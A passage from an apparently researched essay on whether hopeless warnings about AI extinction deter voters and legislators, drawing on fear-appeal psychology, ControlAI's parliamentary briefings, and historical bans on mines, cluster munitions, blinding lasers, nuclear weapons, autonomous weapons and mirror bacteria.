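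Few people treated AI as a priority, so there was little attention to lose. Downs's cycle requires a period when most of the public is alarmed, and extinction risk from AI may not have had one yet. It is closer to Downs's first stage than to his fourth, because some experts are alarmed but the public is mostly thinking about other things, and no government has asked anyone to pay for a solution.

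## Do hopeless messages make voters and legislators turn away?

Downs expected some people to stop thinking about a problem once they learned how hard it would be to solve. Psychologists who study frightening health warnings have a more detailed account of when this happens and have tested it in many experiments. More than half of these used university students, often reading about risks such as smoking, so the results may not carry over to legislators hearing about superintelligence.

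### Witte's model of fear

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why the same warning leads one person to act and another to look away. In her model, people who hear a warning first judge how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message. If it seems large, they become afraid and then judge whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy).

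If she is confident on both points, she tries to deal with the danger, which Witte called danger control. If she is not, she turns to what Witte called fear control and deals with her fear instead, by avoiding the subject, deciding that the warning is exaggerated or getting annoyed with whoever gave it. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative*, a study of warnings about alcohol, treats the split between these two processes as the core of the model. For example, drivers who hear that they could drown in the underpass will take another road if there is one. If the underpass is their only way to work, they may tell themselves that the engineer worries too much.

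A warning that superintelligence will kill everyone and that nobody can align it describes about as large a threat as possible and rules out one remedy. In Witte's model, the listener's response depends on whether she believes in another remedy. MIRI proposes a ban, which might work, but an ordinary voter cannot enact one herself. She can vote, join a campaign or write to her representative, but she may doubt that any of these would help. A legislator has more power, but a backbencher acting alone has only a little more.

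### Fear appeals with and without a remedy

A fear appeal is a message that stresses the harm people will suffer unless they do what it recommends. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. In each experiment, researchers gave some people a more frightening message and others a less frightening one or none, then measured whether attitudes, intentions or behaviour moved in the recommended direction.

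The table gives the average effects in standard deviations (d). The last column converts them into the chance that a random person who got the frightening message scored higher than a random person in the comparison group, assuming normally distributed scores. A 50% chance means no effect.

| Messages | Average effect (d) | 95% confidence interval | Chance of a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 58% |
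| With a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 62% |
| Without one | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 56% |

An efficacy statement assures people that the recommended action works, that they can do it, or both. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested a strong and a weak version of the claim that fear appeals need these statements. The strong version is that fear appeals without efficacy statements backfire, leaving people further from the recommendation than if nobody had frightened them. The weak version is that such appeals still work, but less well. The results support the weak version and contradict the strong one, and the researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average.

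They also compared high with moderate levels of fear, using 21 samples, and found almost no difference (d = −0.05). The confidence interval runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so an effect in either direction is possible. The result is mildly reassuring for MIRI, but it also suggests that MIRI's blunt warnings do little to help it.

However, a message that doesn't mention efficacy is different from one that denies it. All fear appeals recommend something, and a smoker who reads about lung cancer already knows that she could stop smoking. But a researcher who says that alignment is hopeless tells people that the obvious remedy will fail.

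Some of the individual experiments come closer to this, because they varied how effective the remedy seemed. Wong and Cappella (2009) found that a more frightening anti-smoking message had no effect when efficacy was low (d = −0.01) but a large one when it was high (0.81), with nearly 280 people in each comparison. Self and Rogers (1990) found that a frightening message backfired when efficacy was low (−0.55) but worked when it was high (0.64), with only 42 people in each comparison. By contrast, Wurtele and Maddux (1987) found that a frightening message about exercise worked best with no efficacy statement (1.42) and had no useful effect when it assured people only that they were able to exercise (−0.11), with 40 people in each comparison. A frightening message may well backfire if people have been convinced that the remedy is useless, but these experiments are too small and inconsistent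 to show how often.

The experiments have other limits. Participants read the message because a researcher asked them to. People at home can ignore it, as Witte expected people who feel helpless to do. Only 71 of the 248 samples included a measure of fear. Behaviour is also harder to change than opinion. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions, but only one study had measured behaviour, and fear made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a dispute after the 2015 results in which some researchers maintained that fear appeals provoke defensive reactions and work only in rare cases.

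Fear appeals were about twice as effective when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated (effect size 0.43), as when they recommended a repeated one (0.21). If the same is true in politics, frightening legislators may be more effective at getting their signatures than at getting them to work on a bill for three years.

### Gloomy climate messages

Climate change is a closer comparison than smoking because nobody can solve it alone. In *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization* (2019), Jennifer Marlon and colleagues surveyed Americans about their reasons for hope and doubt. People who doubted that humans could do anything about climate change were less likely to support climate policies and less willing to take political action. But people who thought humans could solve the problem but might fail were more supportive. Pessimism therefore seems to go with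 inaction only when people think action is impossible. As with Rhodes and Kulin's survey of climate arguments, the direction of causation is unclear.

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger experiment, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. They randomly assigned people to one of 11 short interventions or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One intervention used "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change. Others described successful collective action, made the problem feel closer to home or asked people to write a letter for a child to read in the future.

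The gloomy messages had different effects on different outcomes:

- **Sharing information.** Willingness to share a fact about climate change on social media rose by 12.1%, more than with any other intervention. It rose even among people who mostly did not believe in climate change.
- **Support for climate policy.** The average did not fall. But support did fall among people whose initial belief in climate change was low to moderate, roughly below 65 on a scale of 0 to 100.
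- **Effort.** Participants could pay for up to eight trees by completing pages of a tedious task, in which they picked out certain numbers. People who had read the gloomy messages completed fewer pages than the control group.

The result for trees looks like fear control, and Vlasceanu and colleagues mention helplessness as a possible cause. They also suggest that people may have run out of patience, since the interventions that reduced tree planting took the longest to complete. When the researchers adjusted for completion time, some interventions still reduced tree planting, while five others increased it.

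Sharing is the outcome closest to the public agenda, so gloomy messages may help put a danger on that agenda while making people less willing to do tedious work to address it. The message about collective action did better on policy. It raised support among people with moderate to high initial belief, but nobody tested it together with the gloomy message.

The fall in policy support among doubters is worrying for people who warn about AI. Average belief in climate change in the study was 85.7 out of 100, so the doubters were a minority. In Jain's poll, most American voters were doubters about extinction from AI. However, people who doubt AI risk may react less defensively, because many of them have hardly thought about it, whereas many people who doubt climate change have spent years on one side of a political argument.

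The gloomy messages were also about how bad climate change would be, which is different from saying the problem is hopeless. A person can describe a terrible future and still insist that people can prevent it.

### Solution aversion

Witte's model implies that offering an effective remedy makes a warning more persuasive. In *Solution Aversion* (2014), the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay argued that the choice of remedy also matters, because people doubt a problem more when they dislike the solution that comes with it.

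In one experiment, Americans read a scientific statement that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit this century, together with a proposed policy. Among Republicans, 22% accepted that temperatures would rise by at least that much when the policy was government regulation, such as a carbon tax, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market and green technology. The choice of policy made little difference among Democrats, who had less reason to object to either one. Another experiment found a similar reaction on the left, where supporters of gun control rated violent home break-ins as less of a problem when the proposed solution was to loosen gun laws.

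The remedy is logically irrelevant to how much the planet will warm or how often burglars are violent. But it is easier to reject a warning than to accept it and have to support a policy one hates. A driver who would lose her route to work if the council closed an underpass has a similar reason to decide that it does not flood often.

A proposal to ban superintelligence may therefore reduce belief in the danger among people who dislike government control. A libertarian who hears about the danger and MIRI's draft agreement in the same speech may be more inclined to dismiss the danger as science fiction. The effect should be weaker, or even reversed, among people who already distrust technology companies and would like to see them stopped.

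Advocates therefore face a trade-off, because the remedy has to seem effective on Witte's account and tolerable on Campbell and Kay's. A worldwide ban might be effective, but many people find it hard to tolerate. Voluntary audits are easier to accept but would hardly reassure anyone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone. Advocates could discuss the danger first and the remedy later, but that may not work for long if the remedy is a well-publicised ban, and Witte would expect some listeners to stop paying attention before they heard it.

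Campbell and Kay measured what people said a few minutes after reading a text about subjects that already divided American parties. AI doesn't yet divide people as neatly, so solution aversion may be weaker for AI for now.

### Experiments on AI risk messages

In three experiments reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants worried more about these present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

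This is some evidence against the idea that talk of doom makes people disengage, since concern rose on one subject without falling on the others. But Hoes and Gilardi tested whether one kind of AI risk distracts from another. They did not vary whether the danger had a remedy, so they could not compare "nobody can align it" with "nobody can align it, so governments should forbid it". They also measured concern right after people read a headline, and that concern is much easier to change than what people will ask of their representatives a year later.

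### ControlAI's briefings in the UK

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence, has made the best-documented attempt to give legislators this kind of warning. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes the meetings she led for the group between September 2024 and February 2026. She gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 only to their staff. The sample was 42% members of the House of Commons (MPs), 35% members of the House of Lords and 22% members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

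ControlAI asked each of them to support a statement of three short paragraphs. In the first, supporters note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In the second, they praise specialised AI and warn that superintelligence "would compromise national and global security". In the third, they say that the UK can have the benefits of AI and limit the risks through binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

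Staffers and MPs who saw the statement early predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By May 2025, one in three of the legislators García Martínez had met had signed, according to her earlier account, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). By February 2026, the statement had more than 100 supporters.

These results show that a warning of extinction doesn't put off all legislators, or even nearly all. But the statement is not a hopeless message. It doesn't address whether alignment is possible, and its last paragraph is cheerful. ControlAI does believe that nobody can develop superintelligence safely, and it discussed a prohibition more directly as parliamentarians came to know the subject, but signing the statement only commits a legislator to regulation. ControlAI also had remedies to offer in the briefings. García Martínez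 lists an independent regulator, licences for training models above 10²⁵ operations, and a power to prohibit superintelligence. Every legislator who heard about the danger also heard that Parliament could do something about it, so the briefings cannot show how legislators would have responded to the warning alone.

### What moved legislators and what put them off

García Martínez found that parliamentarians took the risk more seriously when she showed them who else did. She gave them the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 and let them read the list of signatories. Polls and newspaper articles also helped by showing that constituents cared. After the first 40 or 50 supporters, signatures became easier to get because members introduced her to colleagues and felt safer joining people they trusted.

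The main obstacle was time, because an MP typically has three to five staff, most of them busy with constituents' problems. Of the parliamentarians she had met by May 2025, 80% to 85% were only somewhat familiar with AI. A staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and not very good ones. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any project that was too dangerous.

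She did meet some defeatism, but it was about government rather than alignment. Some parliamentarians pointed out that nobody had been able to remove even videos of suicides from the internet, and asked how anyone could manage something as powerful as advanced AI. García Martínez replied that this was a reason to act before companies released the technology.

Another parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The parliamentarian said it was possible to go home "very aware" and still not know what to do. García Martínez has since brought up practical next steps earlier in the conversation, so that the problem does not seem discouraging or irrelevant. Witte would have recommended this change, but the evidence here is one remark from one meeting.

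### How much the signatures show

A 2026 assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, co-written by the user lgonza, compares ControlAI's results with those of eight other British campaigns. By 5 May 2026 ControlAI had 125 signatories, 93 of them in Westminster. About 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting.

The assessment is not independent of ControlAI. Its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also commented on a draft. The authors disclose all of this. Most of their data on ControlAI comes from ControlAI itself.

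They conclude that ControlAI recruited parliamentarians unusually fast, at about 94 a year, and with unusually few staff, at about 31 a year for each of its three parliamentary advisers. Their own figures support the first claim, since the next fastest campaign, for a referendum on EU membership in 2011, signed up 87 MPs in a year. The second claim is less clear. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, recruited about 45 parliamentarians a year with one or two parliamentary staff, or between 22 and 45 for each, a range that includes ControlAI's 31. The comparison is also rough, because Zero Hour had many more volunteers and a much more familiar subject.

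At a conversion rate of 48.5%, the just over 160 meetings that lgonza reports would have produced about 78 signatories. Something like 45 of the 125 signatories therefore seem to have signed without a meeting, or before theirs began, perhaps because of colleagues or constituents. Those signatures are a success for the campaign, but dividing all signatures by the number of briefings would exaggerate what a briefing achieves.

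Self-selection is a larger problem. ControlAI wrote to as many parliamentarians as it could, and those who agreed to a 45-minute briefing on the dangers of AI were presumably more curious or worried than those who never replied. Neither account gives the number who ignored or declined the invitation. If, hypothetically, 600 parliamentarians were invited, 78 signatures from meetings would be 13% of those approached.

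There was also no control group of similar parliamentarians whom ControlAI did not contact. García Martínez acknowledges that sexualised deepfakes and rapid progress in AI were making the subject more prominent over the same months. Some signatories might have come to the same view without her. The assessment acknowledges that it cannot determine how many, but concludes that ControlAI was clearly the main reason that parliamentarians spoke out.

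Legislators who sign a statement may not go on to work on the issue. In a discussion of *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, a post that defends ControlAI's methods, a critic counted only 35 MPs among the 112 signatories at the time, or about 5% of the House of Commons. The critic looked up five of them and found that one had given a speech about superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing about AI or comments on deepfakes, sexualised images or the climate impact of data centres. A motion about the risks of AI chatbots, mainly to children, had attracted 33 MPs. Another commenter argued that information may be enough to get legislators to sign a vague statement, but that they will not pass a law that costs companies a lot of money unless somebody persuades them of the whole argument. Some signatories have done more, including proposing emergency powers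 to shut down AI systems.

The rise in the signing rate from one in three to nearly one in two fits the idea that practical next steps help, but social pressure, news coverage and practice could also explain it. ControlAI could separate these explanations fairly easily. Before each first briefing, staff could toss a coin to decide whether to present the next steps at the start or at the end, and neither order would require saying anything untrue. An 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between a third and a half would require about 270 briefings, nearly twice as many as García Martínez gave in 18 months.

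## When has a judgement that a technology cannot be made safe or humane led to a ban?

Governments have agreed to several bans after being persuaded that better engineering would not make a technology safe or humane enough. They did so even though a ban, unlike a signed statement, takes a weapon away from an army or a product away from a company. Most of these bans cover weapons, because the law of war already forbids weapons that soldiers cannot aim at military targets alone and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Campaigners can argue that a weapon breaks one of these rules, and its defenders can reply that a better design would comply.

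Much of the bargaining has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that members extend by adding protocols on particular weapons. Members decide by consensus, so any one country can block a proposal. To judge what a ban achieved, it helps to know whether armies had a substitute for the weapon, whether the countries with the largest stocks joined, and whether anybody stopped using it.

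### Anti-personnel mines

An anti-personnel mine explodes when anyone steps on it, whether a soldier during the war or a farmer ten years later. By the 1990s, engineers could limit how long a mine stayed dangerous by designing it to blow itself up after a set period. If that fails, the mine's battery runs down and leaves it inert.

CCW members accepted this fix in May 1996, when they amended their protocol on mines. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) describes the new version as distinguishing "smart" mines from "dumb" ones. At least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery had to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 could still work after 120 days. Armies could keep laying long-lived mines by hand if they fenced and monitored the minefield.

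Campaigners rejected self-destructing mines, which on paper were a good fix for the scattered mines, because they are as indiscriminate as ordinary mines until they destroy themselves, and because people clearing the land have to treat every dud as live. An exemption for advanced mines would also have encouraged poorer armies to demand one for theirs. The campaign's evidence was mostly about victims rather than how mines work. Rosert and Sauer mention data from field hospitals, photographs of people who had lost limbs, and studies suggesting that mines had a negligible effect on the outcome of conflicts.

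Canada then invited governments that wanted a complete ban to negotiate outside the CCW. Only supporters of a ban had full voting rights, and decisions needed only a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for several exceptions, including one for self-destructing mines that it packed together with anti-tank mines, and did not sign when the others refused them. China, India and Russia did not take part. The Ottawa Convention of December 1997 bans all anti-personnel mines that are set off by their victims, no matter how briefly the mines stay active. It still allows anti-vehicle mines and devices that a soldier fires by remote control.

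More than 160 countries eventually joined the convention, and they have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Rosert and Sauer wrote in 2020 that it had almost ended the use, production and trade of these mines, and had influenced even countries that hadn't joined. Russia has since laid them across large parts of Ukraine.

### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets. Some fail to explode on landing, and people find them later. Manufacturers again offered self-destruct mechanisms as the solution. The best-known example was the Israeli M85 bomblet, which supposedly failed less than 1% of the time. When governments began negotiating a cluster munitions treaty in 2007, some wanted to ban only bomblets without a self-destruct mechanism, or only those with a failure rate above a fixed limit, such as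 1%.

Israel had fired M85s into southern Lebanon the year before, so researchers could check the claim. King, Dullum and Østern (2007) examined the strike sites and estimated in *M85* that about 10% of the bomblets had failed. The rates at the three sites with the best data were 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%. The method was conservative because it left out cases where a whole container had failed to open properly.

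Some M85 bomblets failed because they arm themselves by spinning, and a shell fired with a larger charge spins faster than some of their parts can stand. Others were damaged when the shell ejected them or when they collided in the air. If the damage came before a bomblet had armed, neither its main fuze nor its self-destruct mechanism could work. Tests had missed much of this because testers used hard ground, where the main fuze nearly always worked, leaving the self-destruct mechanism almost untested.

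King and colleagues also argued that even a 1% failure rate would be too high. British forces fired about 100,000 M85s around Basra in 2003, according to a presentation by Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian group that clears unexploded weapons. A 1% failure rate would have left about 1,000 duds, and a 10% rate about 10,000. This argument was probably the more durable of the two, because it does not depend on how one bomblet performed in one war.

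The study's funder and publisher both had an interest in its result. Norway's foreign ministry paid for it while Norway was leading the negotiations, and Norwegian People's Aid, which published it, was campaigning for a ban. However, Norway had M85s in its stockpile, so a finding that they were unreliable was inconvenient for its army. The M85 was also more reliable than the alternatives. Human Rights Watch's *Flooding South Lebanon* reports that many of the submunitions Israel used in 2006 seem to have failed about 25% of the time.

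Britain had wanted to keep its M85s but gave them up during the final negotiations in Dublin in May 2008. The treaty set no maximum failure rate, but it exempted weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighed more than four kilograms, could find a single target, and had electronic devices to destroy or deactivate itself. So governments rejected one technical fix but accepted another, which gave armies a substitute.

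The United States, Russia, China and Israel did not join the ban. In 2008 the United States adopted the 1% standard for itself and promised to stop using cluster munitions that did not meet it by the end of 2018. It dropped the deadline in 2017 because it had too few replacements that met the standard, which supports King and colleagues' doubts. In 2023 it began sending Ukraine older shells that officials said failed no more than 2.35% of the time. Norwegian People's Aid's *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine* puts the realistic figure at 20% or more.

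### Blinding lasers

Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, but a powerful enough laser can destroy a person's retina from far away. Goggles can block particular wavelengths, but not every wavelength an enemy might choose, and surgeons could not repair the damage. The judgement was therefore that nobody could make this injury acceptable, whereas the arguments over mines and cluster munitions were about whether a device would work.

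At first, few governments were interested in banning blinding lasers. When the subject came up in the 1970s, diplomats classed lasers with future weapons, which seemed less urgent than napalm. Sweden and Switzerland raised it again in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) then held four meetings of technical, medical and legal experts between 1989 and 1991. It relied on expertise to persuade governments instead of shaming them in public. It had to answer the objection that blinding a soldier is better than killing him. Its experts described sudden, permanent blindness as an exceptionally severe handicap that often brings depression and isolation.

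The United States went from opposing a ban on blinding lasers to leading support for one, but it insisted on a narrow text. France and Germany had wanted a broader ban on blinding as a method of warfare. The protocol that members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted in October 1995 covers only laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies could keep their laser rangefinders and still use lasers against an enemy's optical sensors. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council have joined the protocol, and no army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale.

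This is the only one of the four weapons bans in which the main military powers took part. They gave up very little, because they had not yet made the weapon part of their plans and had many other ways to kill or disable soldiers.

### Nuclear weapons

In March 2013 Norway invited governments and relief agencies to Oslo to discuss what they could do for survivors after a nuclear explosion. The Norwegian chair concluded that no state or international body was likely to cope adequately with the immediate emergency, and that building the capacity to do so might be impossible. The ICRC had similar evidence from Hiroshima, where the bomb killed or injured about 90% of the doctors.

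This comes closer than the other cases to saying a problem has no solution, and it led to a treaty quite quickly. After two more conferences, 122 countries voted in July 2017 for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, whose preamble states that the consequences of nuclear weapons "cannot be adequately addressed". Rosert and Sauer credit the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons with bringing the public back into the debate, reviving the scientific evidence and assembling a broad coalition.

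None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty, and neither has any member of NATO. The five largest nuclear powers boycotted the Oslo meeting, but they could have accepted its finding without changing their policy. If nobody can help the survivors of a nuclear attack, a government could conclude either that no country should have the weapons or that it must keep enough of them to deter an attack. Governments that rely on deterrence drew the second conclusion, and they see no substitute for the weapons. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but 72 of those years came before the treaty.

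### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anybody approving the strike. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the person who switches it on may not know what it will hit, when or where. Campaigners have mainly argued that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, an argument modelled on the one that worked against mines.

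Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, support a ban but think it should not rest on machines' inability to tell civilians from combatants. They agree that no present or foreseeable software can recognise a civilian, because that takes an understanding of social context. But software improves, so the argument has a "possible expiration date". If machines ever become better than human soldiers at identifying combatants, the same argument will favour using machines, as opponents of a ban already point out. The argument also implies that autonomous weapons are acceptable wherever there are few civilians, such as on the high seas, and that there is nothing wrong with letting them kill soldiers.

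Rosert and Sauer instead propose human dignity as the main argument for banning autonomous weapons. They argue that a machine does not understand what it means to take a life, so it treats the person it kills as a data point, however accurate it is. Critics say that dignity is vague and that the victim is dead either way. Rosert and Sauer reply that "proportionality" is vague too, and that a society loses something when nobody in it bears the burden of having killed.

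The dignity argument should last longer because technical progress can't weaken it. But field evidence can't strengthen it either, a drawback that Rosert and Sauer don't discuss. King and colleagues could count duds in Lebanese fields, which made the 1% claim hard to defend. Nobody can measure an affront to dignity, so a general who doesn't already see one has little reason to change his mind.

In their 2020 article, Rosert and Sauer added that autonomy is hard to ban because it is a function that an army can add to almost any weapon and switch on only for some tasks. An autonomous weapon may also look just like a remotely operated drone. They therefore recommended requiring human control over attacks instead of prohibiting a type of weapon.

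CCW members have discussed the subject since 2014. The chair of a group of government experts told a United Nations committee that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but had not decided whether it should be binding. In October, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this.

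Members agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a significant achievement, and the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. There is still no treaty, although autonomous weapons are already on the battlefield in Ukraine, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026).

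The campaigns against mines and cluster munitions each left the CCW after one failed conference, as World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* points out. The campaign against autonomous weapons could also leave, and might well get a treaty. But if the three countries that blocked binding rules in Geneva stayed out, the treaty could have as little effect on the main holders of autonomous weapons as the nuclear weapons treaty has had on nuclear-armed states.

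### Withdrawals from the mine and cluster treaties

Lithuania's decision to leave the cluster munitions treaty is a rough test of Rosert and Sauer's warning about expiry. In September 2024, Lithuania became the first country to give notice that it was leaving. It claimed "significant advancements" in the technology since 2008, including better self-destruct mechanisms.

Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of re-release* (2025), which accompanied a new edition of the M85 study, denies this, saying that no cluster munition on the market or in development changes the study's main conclusions. It also repeats the argument from scale, using missiles that come in two versions, one with a single warhead and one with 950 bomblets. If 10% of the warheads and 10% of the bomblets failed, 500 single-warhead missiles would leave 50 duds and 500 cluster missiles would leave 47,500.

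If Norwegian People's Aid is right, a ban based on technical failure can weaken even when the technology has not improved, because a government that wants the weapon back only has to claim that it has improved. Lithuania, which borders Belarus and the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, would probably not have taken an interest in self-destruct mechanisms if Russia had not invaded Ukraine.

The mine ban has lost more members. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 and had left by February 2026. Ukraine, which could not formally leave while it was at war, announced that it was suspending the convention. These governments mainly cited the military threat from Russia, which had never joined, and did not need to show that mines had become safer. A better moral argument would probably not have kept them in. Most members have stayed, but few of them expect a Russian invasion.

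### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things can be left-handed or right-handed, but life on Earth uses only one form of each of the main ones. For example, DNA is right-handed, and proteins consist of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Nobody has made one, but some biologists had regarded doing so as a long-term goal.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that kill bacteria mostly work by fitting molecules of a particular shape, so they might not stop a mirror bacterium, which could then spread without limit. One possible fix was to engineer the organism so that it could not survive outside the laboratory, but the scientists rejected it. According to UNIAN's *"Дзеркальні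 бактерії" можуть наражати на небезпеку все життя на Землі*, a Ukrainian news report, they wrote that even mirror organisms with built-in containment should not be created unless strong evidence shows that they would not be exceptionally dangerous.

The judgement rested on a 299-page analysis of existing biology, because no experiment could safely settle the question. It carried unusual weight because of who made it. Kate Adamala, the paper's lead author, had been one of four principal investigators on a large US grant for research on mirror cells. Single mirror molecules also offered a substitute, since they cannot reproduce and may make longer-lasting drugs, and the scientists wanted research on them to continue.

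Institutions have responded quickly to the danger of mirror cells, given that the scientists thought it was at least a decade away. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss it. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that two American funders said they would not support such work. In October, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments. The World Health Organization published an explanation of the danger in February 2026.

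The strongest measure so far is in a footnote to the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July. The policy bars federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous, and the footnote states that this includes creating mirror organisms. A researcher who fails to recognise and report prohibited work may lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. But a company can still do this research with its own money, and the policy states that stopping everybody would need further legislation.

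Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, an opinion article from May 2026, gives five reasons why the scientists' moratorium has held:

- the field agreed that nobody could contain the harm;
- no commercial money had gone into the dangerous part of the research;
- the community was small enough to coordinate;
- no state had staked its competitive position on being first;
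- the pioneers were willing to abandon their own work.

The article suggests that the moratorium needed all five, but a single case cannot show that. The moratorium has also been easy to keep so far, because nobody was close to making mirror bacteria. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists who gave the warning do not think anybody is now trying to make them. The moratorium will be harder to keep if a laboratory in another country announces that it is close to succeeding.

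### What the cases have in common

| Technology | Technical fix | Why critics judged it inadequate | Substitute | Did the main holders join? | Use since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines (banned 1997) | Self-destruction | Active mines still cannot recognise civilians | Anti-vehicle mines; devices a soldier fires | Some; not the US, Russia, China or India | Fell sharply, then heavy use in Ukraine |
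| Cluster munitions (banned 2008) | Self-destruction | About 10% of M85s failed in Lebanon | Guided shells; a few larger submunitions | Some; not the US, Russia, China or Israel | Both sides have used them in Ukraine |
| Blinding lasers (banned 1995) | Goggles | They do not block every laser, and doctors cannot restore sight | Many other weapons | Yes | None known on a large scale |
| Nuclear weapons (banned 2017) | Emergency relief | Nobody could help enough survivors | None that deterrence supporters accept | No | None in war, as before the treaty |
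| Autonomous weapons (no treaty) | Better target recognition | Software does not understand who is a civilian | Remotely operated weapons | No treaty to join | Spreading |
| Mirror bacteria (no treaty) | Built-in containment | It might fail, and the harm would be irreversible | Mirror molecules | Nobody has them | None exist |

The judgement that a fix had failed mattered most for cluster munitions. Without it, governments would probably have adopted a treaty that allowed the M85, as they had allowed smart mines in 1996. In both cases, critics of the fix removed a compromise that would otherwise have taken the place of a ban. This is redirection, although most of the people who drove it had wanted a ban from the start.

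Whether the most powerful countries joined a ban seems to have depended more on how much they wanted the weapon. The finding about nuclear weapons was the most hopeless of the four, yet it had the least effect on the countries that own them. Countries do sometimes give up weapons they value, as Britain, France and Germany did when they destroyed stockpiles of mines and cluster munitions. But all three had substitutes, and in 1997 and 2008 they did not expect a war on their own territory.

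### Bans that nobody attempted

All six technologies attracted a serious effort to stop them, and the four weapons treaties are successes of a kind. Technologies that people judged impossible to make safe or humane but kept using are much harder to find, partly because campaigners take up only some of the causes people bring to them.

Suppose experts have judged 50 technologies impossible to make safe, campaigners took up 10 of them, and governments banned 4 of those 10. Somebody who studied only the campaigns would find that 40% led to a ban, even though only 8% of the judgements did. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

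Anti-vehicle mines share the main defect of anti-personnel mines. Either a tank or a bus can set them off, and they stay in the road after the war. But armies value them more, and CCW members tried and failed to agree on new restrictions in 2006. Rosert and Sauer note that the leading humanitarian organisations neglected another weapon, depleted uranium ammunition, and that no international process to ban it followed, though scientists also disagree about how much harm it does.

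The list also leaves out technologies that looked hopelessly dangerous until engineers improved them. Boiler explosions killed thousands of people in the nineteenth century, and better designs and inspections made them rare. A ban in 1850 would have been a mistake, even though it would have looked reasonable at the time. People who expect alignment to work presumably think AI can be made safe too.

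### How far AI resembles these cases

The M85 shows how safety tests of AI could mislead. Its makers tested it honestly, as far as anybody knows, but measured a failure rate about a tenth of the rate in combat because the tests left out the conditions that caused failures. AI developers also have difficulty testing for such conditions. A law that allowed any system that passed a safety test would therefore resemble a treaty with a 1% failure limit, which King and colleagues rejected partly because nobody could accurately check compliance. They could count the duds afterwards and correct the mistake, but if the pessimists are right about superintelligence, there would be no chance to correct a mistake after it happened.

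AI, like autonomous weapons, is also hard to define. General capability increases by degrees, and a dangerous model runs on the same chips as a harmless one. MIRI's draft agreement avoids this problem by limiting training computation, which inspectors can measure, but such a limit is harder to explain to the public than the fact that mines maim civilians. AI also has no photographs of victims to show, and although the same was true of blinding lasers in 1995, people could imagine being blind.

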